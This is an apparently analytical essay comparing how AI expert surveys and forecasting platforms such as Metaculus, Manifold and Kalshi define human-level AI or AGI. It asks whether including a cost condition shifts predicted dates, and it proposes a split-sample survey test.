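Grace and colleagues predicted in 2017 that less demanding definitions of human-level AI would produce earlier dates. Several surveys have used a definition that is less demanding because it leaves out cost. Some produced earlier dates than ESPAI and others didn't. These surveys also differed from ESPAI in the share of tasks, the human standard or the kind of people who answered, so their dates are hard to use as evidence about cost.

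### One definition, 21 years apart

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. Under their definition, a machine has to match or outdo a typical human in "most human professions". In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they explain that they wanted to describe what machines can do and to avoid established terms that respondents might associate with a particular group or opinion. Their explanation doesn't mention price. One expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people have.

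The survey was sent to about 550 people, and 170 replied (31%). The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, which aims to build machines with general rather than specialised abilities. Another 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 belonged to the Greek AI association, and 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most-cited authors.

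In early 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave three groups the same definition. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of the news site The Conversation (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*).

Walsh's experts therefore gave a date about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, although both surveys used the same definition. Walsh had suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to expect HLMI early, and they made up 42% of the older sample. But the most-cited authors in that sample gave a date 11 years earlier than Walsh's experts did, so the AGI researchers can't account for the whole difference.

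The questionnaires differed too. Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before they gave a date for HLMI. Thinking about particular jobs may lead to later dates, as it probably does in ESPAI's FAOL question. Walsh also offered a short list of dates with nothing between 2050 and 2075, and calculated the 2061 figure by interpolating between those two options.

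Walsh's date of 2061 is also the one ESPAI produced less than a year earlier, in 2016, when it asked about every task and required machines to be cheaper than people. The two dates could easily agree by chance, since even two surveys with the same definition can be 21 years apart, so the match doesn't show that the cost clause makes no difference.

### A definition for the general public

In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans about HLMI. Its definition required machines to perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each one, and had no cost condition. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. When GovAI used ESPAI's method to combine the answers, the forecast reached 50% in 2026, 35 years earlier than the date from researchers surveyed in 2016.

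GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the report's chapter on these results, notes that ESPAI's definition is stricter because it requires machines to be "better than all humans at all tasks", but doesn't mention that they must also be cheaper. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the public survey, also co-authored the 2017 paper on ESPAI, so this is another case of people who know the definition well leaving out its cost condition.

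GovAI doubts that the definitions explain why the public expects HLMI so much sooner than researchers do. It says that the gap seems too large, and that a 2017 pilot survey using the ESPAI definition also produced early dates. But the pilot wording it prints describes programs that can "complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average human can", without the ESPAI definition's "every task" or its cost condition. The pilot therefore can't show whether the public would have given later dates under the ESPAI definition.

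Walsh's survey is better evidence for this conclusion, because experts and newspaper readers saw the same definition but gave dates more than 20 years apart. Anyone comparing surveys has to account for who answered before attributing a difference to the cost clause.

### Ninety per cent of tasks, or ninety-nine

Changing the share of tasks can also have a large effect. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, "at or above the level of a typical human", and avoided terms such as HLMI and AGI.

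The paper's description of the questions includes no cost condition. The paper doesn't reprint in full the definitions and instructions that respondents saw on each page of the questionnaire, so one of these could have mentioned price. The highlights of the journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), describe AI systems that "outperform humans" at 90% of tasks, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

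The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems could collectively do half of all paid tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the wait, moving the date from 2043 to 2068. The median for a single system that could do 90% of tasks was 32.5 years.

The same people answered all of these questions on successive pages, and the percentage rose each time, which made the change very noticeable. It also meant that anyone who answered consistently had to give 99% a date at least as late as their date for 90%. People who see only one percentage might pay much less attention to it.

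The survey also supports Walsh's suspicion about AGI researchers. One of the three events was a joint conference on human-level AI, which included the main annual AGI conference. After adjusting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of the joint conference expected to wait roughly half as long as people at the other two events on the questions about 90% or 99% of tasks.

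### The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers

The survey most like ESPAI is the one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences ESPAI used in 2016. Of these, 524 (20%) responded, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts for HLMI.

The abbreviation HLMI now stood for "human-level machine intelligence". Respondents read that machines reach this level when, taken together, they can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person who was paid for each task in 2019. The relevant tasks were those in O*NET, a database of tasks in current American occupations. The definition excluded work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

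Zhang and colleagues give no reason for leaving out cost, though they do explain another change. For narrow milestones such as folding laundry, they asked when AI would publicly achieve them, rather than when it would be feasible, to make the forecasts easier to check later. Zhang and Dafoe probably took the new HLMI definition from the 2018 public survey, which has a very similar one.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between this date and the 2016 survey's 2058.

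### Why the 2016 date became 2058

The original figure from the 2016 survey was 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 because they reanalysed the 2016 answers with the method they used for their own survey. Like ESPAI, they fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. ESPAI then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, but Zhang and colleagues draw a single curve using the median shape and median scale of all the individual curves.

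The difference can be shown with the invented respondents Ana and Ben, whose curves both had a shape of 2, with scales of about 6 and 36 years. Suppose a third respondent, Cleo, has the same shape and a scale of 12 years, giving an even chance of HLMI within 20 years. Cleo's scale is the median, so Zhang and colleagues' method gives 20 years, while averaging the three curves gives 21 years.

Now suppose Ben doubles all his figures because he expects robots to be expensive. The averaged forecast moves to 23 years, but the median stays at 20 because Ben's scale was already the largest. Zhang and colleagues chose their method partly because it is less sensitive to extreme answers. For the same reason, it may not reflect a minority of respondents who give much later dates because of cost.

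### Why 2058 and 2060 don't settle the matter

The new definition left out the cost clause, but it was easier to meet in other ways too. It lowered the share of tasks from all of them to just over 90%, and it compared machines with the median worker. Even so, the forecast date hardly changed, and neither did the wait, which was 42 years from 2016 and 41 years from 2019. The similar dates don't establish that the cost clause makes no difference. By the same reasoning, respondents also ignored the share of tasks, which made a difference of 25 years in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey.

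That is possible, since each person in 2016 and 2019 saw only one definition. But some of the other changes could have pushed the date later and hidden the effect of an easier definition. The new question dropped the instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who allowed for slow adoption or a disaster would have given later dates. Individual answers also vary so much that the surveys, with 259 answers in 2016 and 289 in 2019, could easily have missed a true difference of ten years in either direction.

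Researchers might also have become more pessimistic between the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues could examine this because they recontacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016 and matched 49 people's answers across the two years. These 49 people saw the ESPAI definition, including "more cheaply", both times, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

If all researchers had changed their minds by as much as these 49, the ESPAI definition would have given a date of about 2072 in 2019. The new definition, by dropping cost, lowering the other requirements, or both, would then have brought the date forward by 12 years. This can't be ruled out, but the evidence for it is thin. The shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, and it came only from the 22 people who received fixed years, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. For the 27 who received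 fixed probabilities, the median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the date slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059.

The recontacted group also provides the only comparison of the two wordings within a single year. In 2019, people who saw the cost clause gave a date of 2076, and people who didn't see it gave 2060. We would expect a gap in this direction if cost mattered, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two wordings at random. The recontacted group had already given a slightly later date than the full sample in 2016, and with only 49 people, a 16-year gap could well be due to chance. Even a reliable gap could have come from the words "every task" rather than "more cheaply".

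AI Impacts says on its page about the 2022 survey that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" with its own because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions. It also points to the large framing effects that earlier surveys found.

### Two recent surveys that kept a cost condition

Two surveys from the past two years do mention cost, although their focus on what AI can do at a computer could suggest that their definitions leave it out.

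Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey run by the website AI Digest. It asked for the year with a 50% probability of HLMI that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). The cost clause is the same as ESPAI's, but "cognitive" excludes the physical work for which cost is most likely to cause a long delay. *AI 2025 Forecasts* presents the dates as a chart and doesn't state a median. The respondents came through social media, a mailing list and personal contacts, so they aren't a sample of AI researchers in general.

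These respondents may have been unusually likely to think about money when they read "more cheaply", because other questions in the survey discussed what AI runs cost. The background material for a question about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, listed a run by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that cost about $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for a typical human attempt. It gave the lower cost as the reason the run counted. In a question about a mathematics benchmark, the survey marked the score of OpenAI's o3 as unconfirmed because it wasn't clear what the run had cost.

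The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a panel of experts about AI since June 2025. It also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its April and May 2026 survey asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the survey's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, its inference cost, which is the cost of running the trained model, must be "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

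This condition is more precise than ESPAI's and easier to meet. It counts only running costs, which excludes training, and it allows a machine to cost considerably more than a person. A legal AI system that cost four times as much as a lawyer for the same work could count as AGI but not as HLMI. If the cost of running such systems halved every year, one that just met the limit would match the human price about 2.3 years later. So for computer work, the difference between LEAP's limit and ESPAI's is probably small.

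The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100, so they are less comparable to ESPAI's than they look. The experts' overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

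A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article restates the milestone as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version drops the cost limit and raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best humans.

LEAP's respondents take more time to consider such conditions than ESPAI's do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's first three surveys, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their forecasts. ESPAI took an estimated 16 minutes in 2023. In 2026, LEAP also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Researchers could search LEAP's explanations for references to cost, which would be more informative than searching ESPAI's few optional comments.

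### The definitions compared

The table puts the surveys in order of when people answered. Dates are for a 50% chance.

| Survey | Cost | Share of tasks | Human standard | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Not mentioned | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Cheaper than human workers | Every task | Better than human workers | 2061 |
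| Walsh, 2017 | Not mentioned | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | 2061 (AI experts), 2065 (robotics experts), 2039 (readers) |
| GovAI, US public, 2018 | Not mentioned | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human | 2026 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Not mentioned in the paper | 90% or 99% of paid tasks | At least as good as a typical human | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) |
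| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents, 2019 | Not mentioned | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, recontacted respondents, 2019 | Cheaper than human workers | Every task | Better than human workers | 2076 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Cheaper than human workers | Every task | Better than human workers | 2047 |
| Binksmith and colleagues, 2024–25 | Cheaper than human workers | Every cognitive task | Better than human workers | Chart only |
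| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, 2026 | Up to 5 times the cost of human labor | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | Better than the 90th percentile | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Among AI researchers and other experts, definitions without cost gave dates from 2040 to 2068, and ESPAI's definition gave dates from 2047 to 2076. The ranges mostly overlap, and the same ESPAI definition produced both 2076 and 2047 in surveys only four years apart. If the cost clause adds five years to people's forecasts, it couldn't be detected from this table. The table does make it less likely that nearly everyone added several decades for cost, because the definitions with a cost condition should then have produced clearly later dates, especially as they also cover more tasks.

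### A split-sample test

None of these surveys changed the cost clause alone, but a future ESPAI could. A random half of the HLMI group would see the usual definition, and the other half would read that HLMI exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better than human workers". Everything else would stay the same, including the exclusion for jury members, the feasibility instruction and the assumption about scientific activity. Each half should contain equal numbers of people asked the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the question, since the effect of question format could otherwise hide the effect of cost.

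The number of people required depends on how much individual answers vary. Some people expect HLMI in five years and others in 200, so it is better to compare the logarithms of the waiting times than the times themselves. For a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed for each wording is about

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two typical waits.

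Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough value for σ. They compared people given fixed years with people given fixed probabilities, and their estimate of the difference had a standard error of 0.195. With 289 people in two groups of about equal size, the standard error is 2σ/√289, so σ is about 1.66. This is a wide spread, since one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by more than five.

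The 2023 survey gave a wait of 24 years with the cost clause. The table shows how many people the test would need if the wait without the clause were shorter by various amounts.

| Effect of the clause | Typical wait without it | People per wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22 years | 5,700 | 11,400 |
| 5 years | 19 years | 790 | 1,580 |
| 10 years | 14 years | 150 | 300 |

In 2023, ESPAI collected 1,714 answers about HLMI. A survey of that size could detect an effect of about five years without recruiting more people. It would probably miss an effect of two years, the kind of delay to expect if respondents thought only about software. The analysis should compare individual answers, because the published date can move very little even when many people's answers move a lot.

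The test should also allow for an effect in either direction, since the words "more cheaply" might lead some people to give earlier dates.

If the two halves gave the same dates, it still wouldn't be clear whether respondents had overlooked the clause or had considered it and expected no delay. A follow-up question could help show which. After people submitted their dates, the survey would show them the other wording, point out the difference and ask for their dates again. If many people then gave a later date for the version with cost, they had probably overlooked the clause or given it little weight the first time. If hardly anyone changed their answer, respondents probably expected machines to become cheap soon after becoming able. The follow-up would tend to exaggerate the effect, because people who see two wordings side by side may feel they ought to give different answers.

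A study could also vary whether the definition covers "every task" or "every cognitive task". If the cost clause made forecasts later only for "every task", respondents were probably thinking of expensive robots. The study would need to be much larger, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times the sample needed to detect one effect of the same size.

The main drawback for AI Impacts is that only half of the HLMI answers would be directly comparable with those from earlier years.

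## AGI definitions on Metaculus and other forecasting platforms

AI Impacts only publishes what respondents expect, so it never has to decide whether HLMI has arrived. Forecasting platforms score or pay their users according to what happens, so someone has to settle each question using resolution criteria, which are written rules that specify which observable events count.

"Better and more cheaply than human workers" would be a hard rule to apply, because nobody can test every task and the definition doesn't specify which costs or which workers to compare. People who write questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually choose a short list of tests or a company's announcement instead, and few of their rules mention price.

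### Metaculus's two best-known questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In January 2020 it opened question 3479, on when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single unified software system must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
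- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

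The exam and game criteria limit how much the system may practise, but not what it may cost. A laboratory could use any amount of computing power for each hour of play.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2028 in October 2022. By early 2025 it was 14 October 2026, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2025 to May 2029. The median was 18 October 2025 when a user opened Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, and that date passed with the Atari game still unbeaten. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick considered every test except the Atari game passed, but he credited the passes to three different models (GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronoun test and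 GPT-4 for the SAT), while the rules require a single system to pass all the tests.

Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished another video game, *Portal*, on its own. It took 24 hours and used $571 worth of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. A person would probably finish faster and cost less. If the Metaculus rules had named *Portal* instead of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the expense would not have affected whether the model met them.

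Question 5121, which Metaculus opened in August 2020, concerns the first general AI system and is harder. It also requires a single system, which must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when connected to a suitable robot;
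- average at least 90% on a set of exam-style questions compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try.

An older version of these rules, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject of the exam. The version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the average, so one very weak subject no longer disqualifies a system. In the older text, "unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning in the exam or report its progress on the car. That text also allows the question to be settled by a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

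These rules set no limit on price or computing power. The Turing test indirectly limits running time, since a system that needed a day to write each reply could not hold a two-hour chat, but a system could take a month to assemble the model car. Each of these tests requires only one demonstration, so a developer could pass both with a system too expensive for anyone to use regularly.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 2040 in October 2022 and 4 April 2030 in early 2025. By March 2026, when the question was still open and had about 1,800 forecasters, the median had moved later, to September 2032. Manifold's copy of the question has an expected date of 2036. Part of that difference may be because an expected date is a mean, and a few forecasts for late in the century raise a mean much more than a median.

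*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), an older Metaculus question, has about 2,800 forecasters and a 96% forecast. It is based on an exam in which a machine competes with three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science. According to Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, interviewers spend two hours asking questions designed to favour the humans, and everyone may use the internet. The exam measures the machine's knowledge and speed, but not the cost of its answers.

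### Metaculus questions that involve cost

At least one Metaculus question, *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence*, keeps the HLMI cost clause. Its wording, which covers only cognitive tasks, comes from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey by Binksmith and colleagues. In July 2026, the question's estimate was 11 April 2028.

That is more than four years earlier than the March 2026 estimate for the general AI system, even though doing every cognitive task requires far more than holding a conversation, passing an exam and solving some programming problems. The two dates can be consistent if forecasters expect the model car to be the last task AI masters, because the HLMI version leaves out physical work. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

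These forecasters expected machines to be both better and cheaper by 2028, within 21 months, so even if they considered cost carefully, they can't have added several years for it. Their forecast is consistent with either the ability-only reading or a belief that machines will become cheaper soon after they become better.

Other Metaculus questions avoid the comparison with human costs by focusing on the labor market. The site's Labor Automation Tournament has 93 questions on topics such as the number of software developers employed in the US and unemployment among new graduates. Statistics can settle most questions of this kind. The answers depend on price, but also on regulation, habit and the state of the economy, which the ESPAI feasibility instruction is meant to exclude.

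Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* is about AI doing whole jobs in 2030. The median forecast from 15 forecasters was 9.75%. That figure can't show whether they thought machines would be unable to do the other jobs, too expensive, or not yet in use.

### A limit on training cost

On Manifold, a prediction market that mainly uses play money, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* copies the rules of a Metaculus question. It sets a precise cost limit, but on training the AGI rather than using it to do work. Training must cost no more than $100,000 in 2025 dollars, including electricity and the full market value of the hardware but excluding salaries and experiments before the final training run. The hardware must be on sale to individuals, and the developer may not use cloud computing. The market's probability was 56%, with only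 a handful of traders.

The Manifold question is meant to find out whether governments could control AGI by controlling the supply of chips, so it depends on the cost of creating the system. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on the cost of the work the system does afterwards. An AGI trained for $90,000 would satisfy the Manifold rule, but it could need so much computing power per task that it costs $1,000 an hour to run, which is too expensive for HLMI. An AGI trained for $10 billion could still count as HLMI if it cost $1 an hour to run and its developer spread the training cost over enough work.

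### AGI as a remote worker

Another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, comes closer to the HLMI cost clause. A user called dreev wanted a definition that no system could meet on a technicality, and chose a "drop-in remote worker" that an employer could use in place of a person. Dreev's FAQ covers the case of an extremely slow and expensive machine. A machine doesn't count if it is slower than a person and costs more than hiring one at market rates. If it is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, it could count if it would "commonly make sense" for employers to use it.

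The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter about price than Dreev's rule, because a machine that is faster than a person but costs more does not meet it. Dreev's rule lets employers trade one advantage for another, as customers would in AI Impacts' example if they accepted a slightly worse hairdresser for a lower price.

Dreev later described the standard as met when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI, ignoring legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a person. An employer could get better work only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar, or spend less only by hiring someone barely literate. Dreev then proposed replacing this standard with the competent, expert and virtuoso levels from a Google DeepMind paper. Those levels compare a system's performance with that of skilled people, so adopting them alone would have removed cost from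 the definition again.

Traders on another market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, raised a further problem with defining AGI by jobs. The market's description requires a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and doesn't mention price. When someone suggested using the share of economically valuable remote work that AI can do, a user called Dulaman objected that this would turn the question into one of "logistics and implementation instead of capabilities". Another user replied that the test could be whether AI was able to do the work, not whether firms had adopted it, but admitted this would be harder to judge. AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents to make the same distinction in its feasibility instruction, and can leave them to imagine it because nobody has to resolve a survey question.

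### Announcements, scores and informal forecasts

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, bases its AGI contracts on company announcements rather than tests of AI. One contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and another if any company does. The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* require an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and exclude phrases such as "near-AGI" or "AGI-level". In June 2026, traders gave such a statement a 64% chance before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031.

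CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists the OpenAI contract as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* leaves out "claim", so its title suggests a forecast about technology. In April 2026, the price for an announcement before 2030 was 44%.

That autumn, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI to about that time, adding "I think it might be about this model", meaning GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers doubted that the model's record scores showed general intelligence. Brockman's prediction probably falls short of the explicit statement that the any-company contract requires. A more direct statement could have resolved the contract, even with no change in the model's capabilities or price.

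Other definitions also set no price limit. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a system to score more than 95% on a measure that combines ten equally weighted kinds of cognitive ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The forecasting group Samotsvety defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. In January 2023, its members gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

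When the forecasting company FutureSearch compiled researchers' AGI timelines, it used a definition that requires machines to do most purely cognitive work at better "quality, speed, and cost" than people. But FutureSearch acknowledged that attributing this definition to some of the researchers was "a bit of a stretch", according to a comment on the thread by mckennameyer, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* A reader who saw only the dates could easily assume that every researcher had considered cost.

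### Should the rules include cost?

Anyone resolving a question with a cost clause would need a fair price for both the machine's work and the person's. A commenter on Manifold's *What is the market value of AGI in your opinion?* suggests calculating the cost per agent-hour. If ten agents work for 24 hours, the owner divides the total bill by 240. The commenter also points out that human pay ranges from a farm worker's to a chief executive's. A question writer would have to choose one wage, or a wage for every task, and traders with money at stake would have a reason to dispute the choice.

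AI prices are also hard to interpret and change quickly. A company may subsidise its published price to win customers, or charge far more than the work costs it. If prices halve every year, they fall by about 6% a month, so when a machine and a person cost nearly the same, which one is cheaper could depend on the month someone checks. Prices can also rise again after a question has resolved.

The relevant figures aren't always public, either. Ord found that few people were asking what an hour of an AI agent's work costs, and then asked METR for the cost data from its tests of agents. The people Ord consulted disagreed widely about the trend. Some assumed that the total cost of a task stays the same as agents take on longer tasks, which would make each hour of work much cheaper. Others thought the total was growing exponentially. Forecasters with such different beliefs could read the same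 cost clause carefully and still give very different dates.

Every extra condition also gives people more to dispute. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch users out by gaming resolution criteria. A criterion of "cheaper than a human" would invite such disputes if it didn't specify which human or which costs.

If a definition leaves out cost, a demonstration at any price can satisfy it, even one that changes very little for employers or workers. The ESPAI clause was meant to avoid this problem. People who use the forecast to choose a career or plan a retraining programme would be preparing for changes that might still be years away.

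Cost is practical to measure for a fixed set of tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a reasoning test for $26,000, and a question writer could easily add a spending limit to a test like that. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a market on the RE-Bench research problems, counted only systems operating within "realistic deployment constraints", and it has resolved. The tasks were known in advance, human experts had already attempted them, and AI Digest was responsible for reporting the result. The HLMI definition has none of these advantages. For AGI, the closest practical equivalent is probably a limit set at a stated multiple of human cost on a named set of tasks, much like the one LEAP uses.

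### One expensive system under five definitions

Suppose a company demonstrates a system that passes all the tests for Metaculus's general AI question, including the model car test, and does every cognitive task better than people. Training it cost billions of dollars. It works as fast as a person but costs $2,000 for each hour of human work it replaces, and that hourly cost halves every year while its abilities stay the same. A typical remote worker costs $65 an hour, and the cheapest costs $10. These figures are invented.

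| Definition | At launch: $2,000 an hour | After 5 years: $62.50 | After 8 years: $7.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first general AI system | Met | Met | Met |
| Manifold: remote worker | Not met | Probably met | Met |
| Metaculus: HLMI for cognitive tasks | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Manifold: trained for $100,000 or less | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Kalshi: a company announces AGI | If a company says so | If a company says so | If a company says so |

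The first general AI system therefore arrives eight years before HLMI for cognitive tasks, even though the machine's abilities don't change in that time. After five years, employers would often have a reason to choose the machine, but it would still cost more than the lowest-paid remote workers, so it wouldn't be cheaper at every task. A forecaster who expected prices to fall tenfold a year would predict a gap of less than two and a half years between the launch and HLMI.

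### Do forecasters follow the rules or the headline?

A forecaster who wants to score well should predict when the question's rules will be met, even if they think the rules define AGI poorly. Critics suspect that many forecasters respond to the question's title instead and enter the year they expect something they would call AGI.

In the discussion under dreev's market, a user called Haiku wrote that they always ignore the Turing test in the rules of AGI questions, because they care more about whether AI can replace people. Haiku also said they cared more about "accurate vibes than fake internet points". A user with the same name created the Manifold market on cheaply trained AGI, which sets an exact limit of $100,000. So even someone who writes careful rules may ignore the rules of other people's questions.

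Dreev's market also shows that people will bet before the rules are settled. Its description included a warning in capital letters not to trade until users had agreed on a definition of AGI. They traded anyway, and dreev remarked that the warnings were "going unheeded".

After the creator of the market on AGI before 2026 deleted their account, the remaining traders couldn't agree on what they had been betting on. Dreev proposed settling the market by the rules of another one based on a demanding Turing test. One trader objected that they had put money into this market because they thought the Turing test was a bad standard. Another argued that the description required a system to learn quickly and from experience, which a remote worker might not need to do. Some of these traders had evidently thought about the wording, but they hadn't all been forecasting the same event.

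Other users pay close attention to individual conditions. On the market about weakly general AI, one person bet 500 units of play money against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. On the market about cheaply trained AGI, a trader placed only a small bet and asked to be told when the Metaculus criteria were final, because it mattered whether a base model had to be open source.

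These comments all come from people who chose to write them, so they can't show how common either habit is. Most are from Manifold, where traders usually bet play money and have less reason to read the rules than Kalshi's traders do. Even on Metaculus, forecasters have little incentive to follow the rules on a question that may not resolve for decades.

These comments also don't show whether forecasters ignore price in particular. ESPAI respondents have even less reason to follow the exact wording, because nobody will ever score their answers. But they see the cost clause in the main definition, while a Metaculus user can read the title and enter a date without opening the rules.

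Some forecasters also think the question's rules no longer match its title. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that whichever system resolves the general AI question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The market has only seven traders, so this is little more than a few people's opinion. If they are right, forecasters who follow the rules should give earlier dates than those who go by the title.

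### Comparing Metaculus dates with HLMI dates

The 2025 journal paper on ESPAI presents Metaculus's forecasts alongside its own. This gives a rough idea of the range of opinion, but the gap between the dates doesn't measure how much more optimistic Metaculus users are than AI researchers, because the forecasts were for different events, even when they were made in the same year. In 2022, the survey forecast for HLMI was 2060, while the Metaculus forecast that October for the first general AI system was 2040.

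Some differences between the definitions make the Metaculus date earlier. A system only needs to pass a handful of tests rather than do every task, it can cost any amount, and it has to succeed at the hardest tests only once. Other differences make the date later. HLMI can consist of many specialised machines, but the general AI system must be unified, and somebody must announce it publicly. The Turing test also requires a machine to pass as human, which HLMI might exclude, as it does tasks such as jury service.

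Metaculus forecasters also have to allow for major disruptions to science, which respondents to ESPAI's HLMI question are told to disregard. On the general AI question, a war between China and Taiwan received 84 votes as a factor affecting the date, more than any other factor Longterm Wiki lists.

The forecasters and the aggregation methods also differ. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and it reports a median instead of averaging probability curves as ESPAI does. The most recent full ESPAI figures date from 2023, so any difference between them and a 2026 Metaculus forecast also reflects more than two years of AI progress.

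No single correction would convert a Metaculus date into a survey date, because some of these differences make the Metaculus date earlier and others make it later. Comparing forecasts from the same year removes one difference. Choosing a Metaculus question about cognitive tasks removes another only if the survey's date is also limited to cognitive tasks, and the HLMI date is not.

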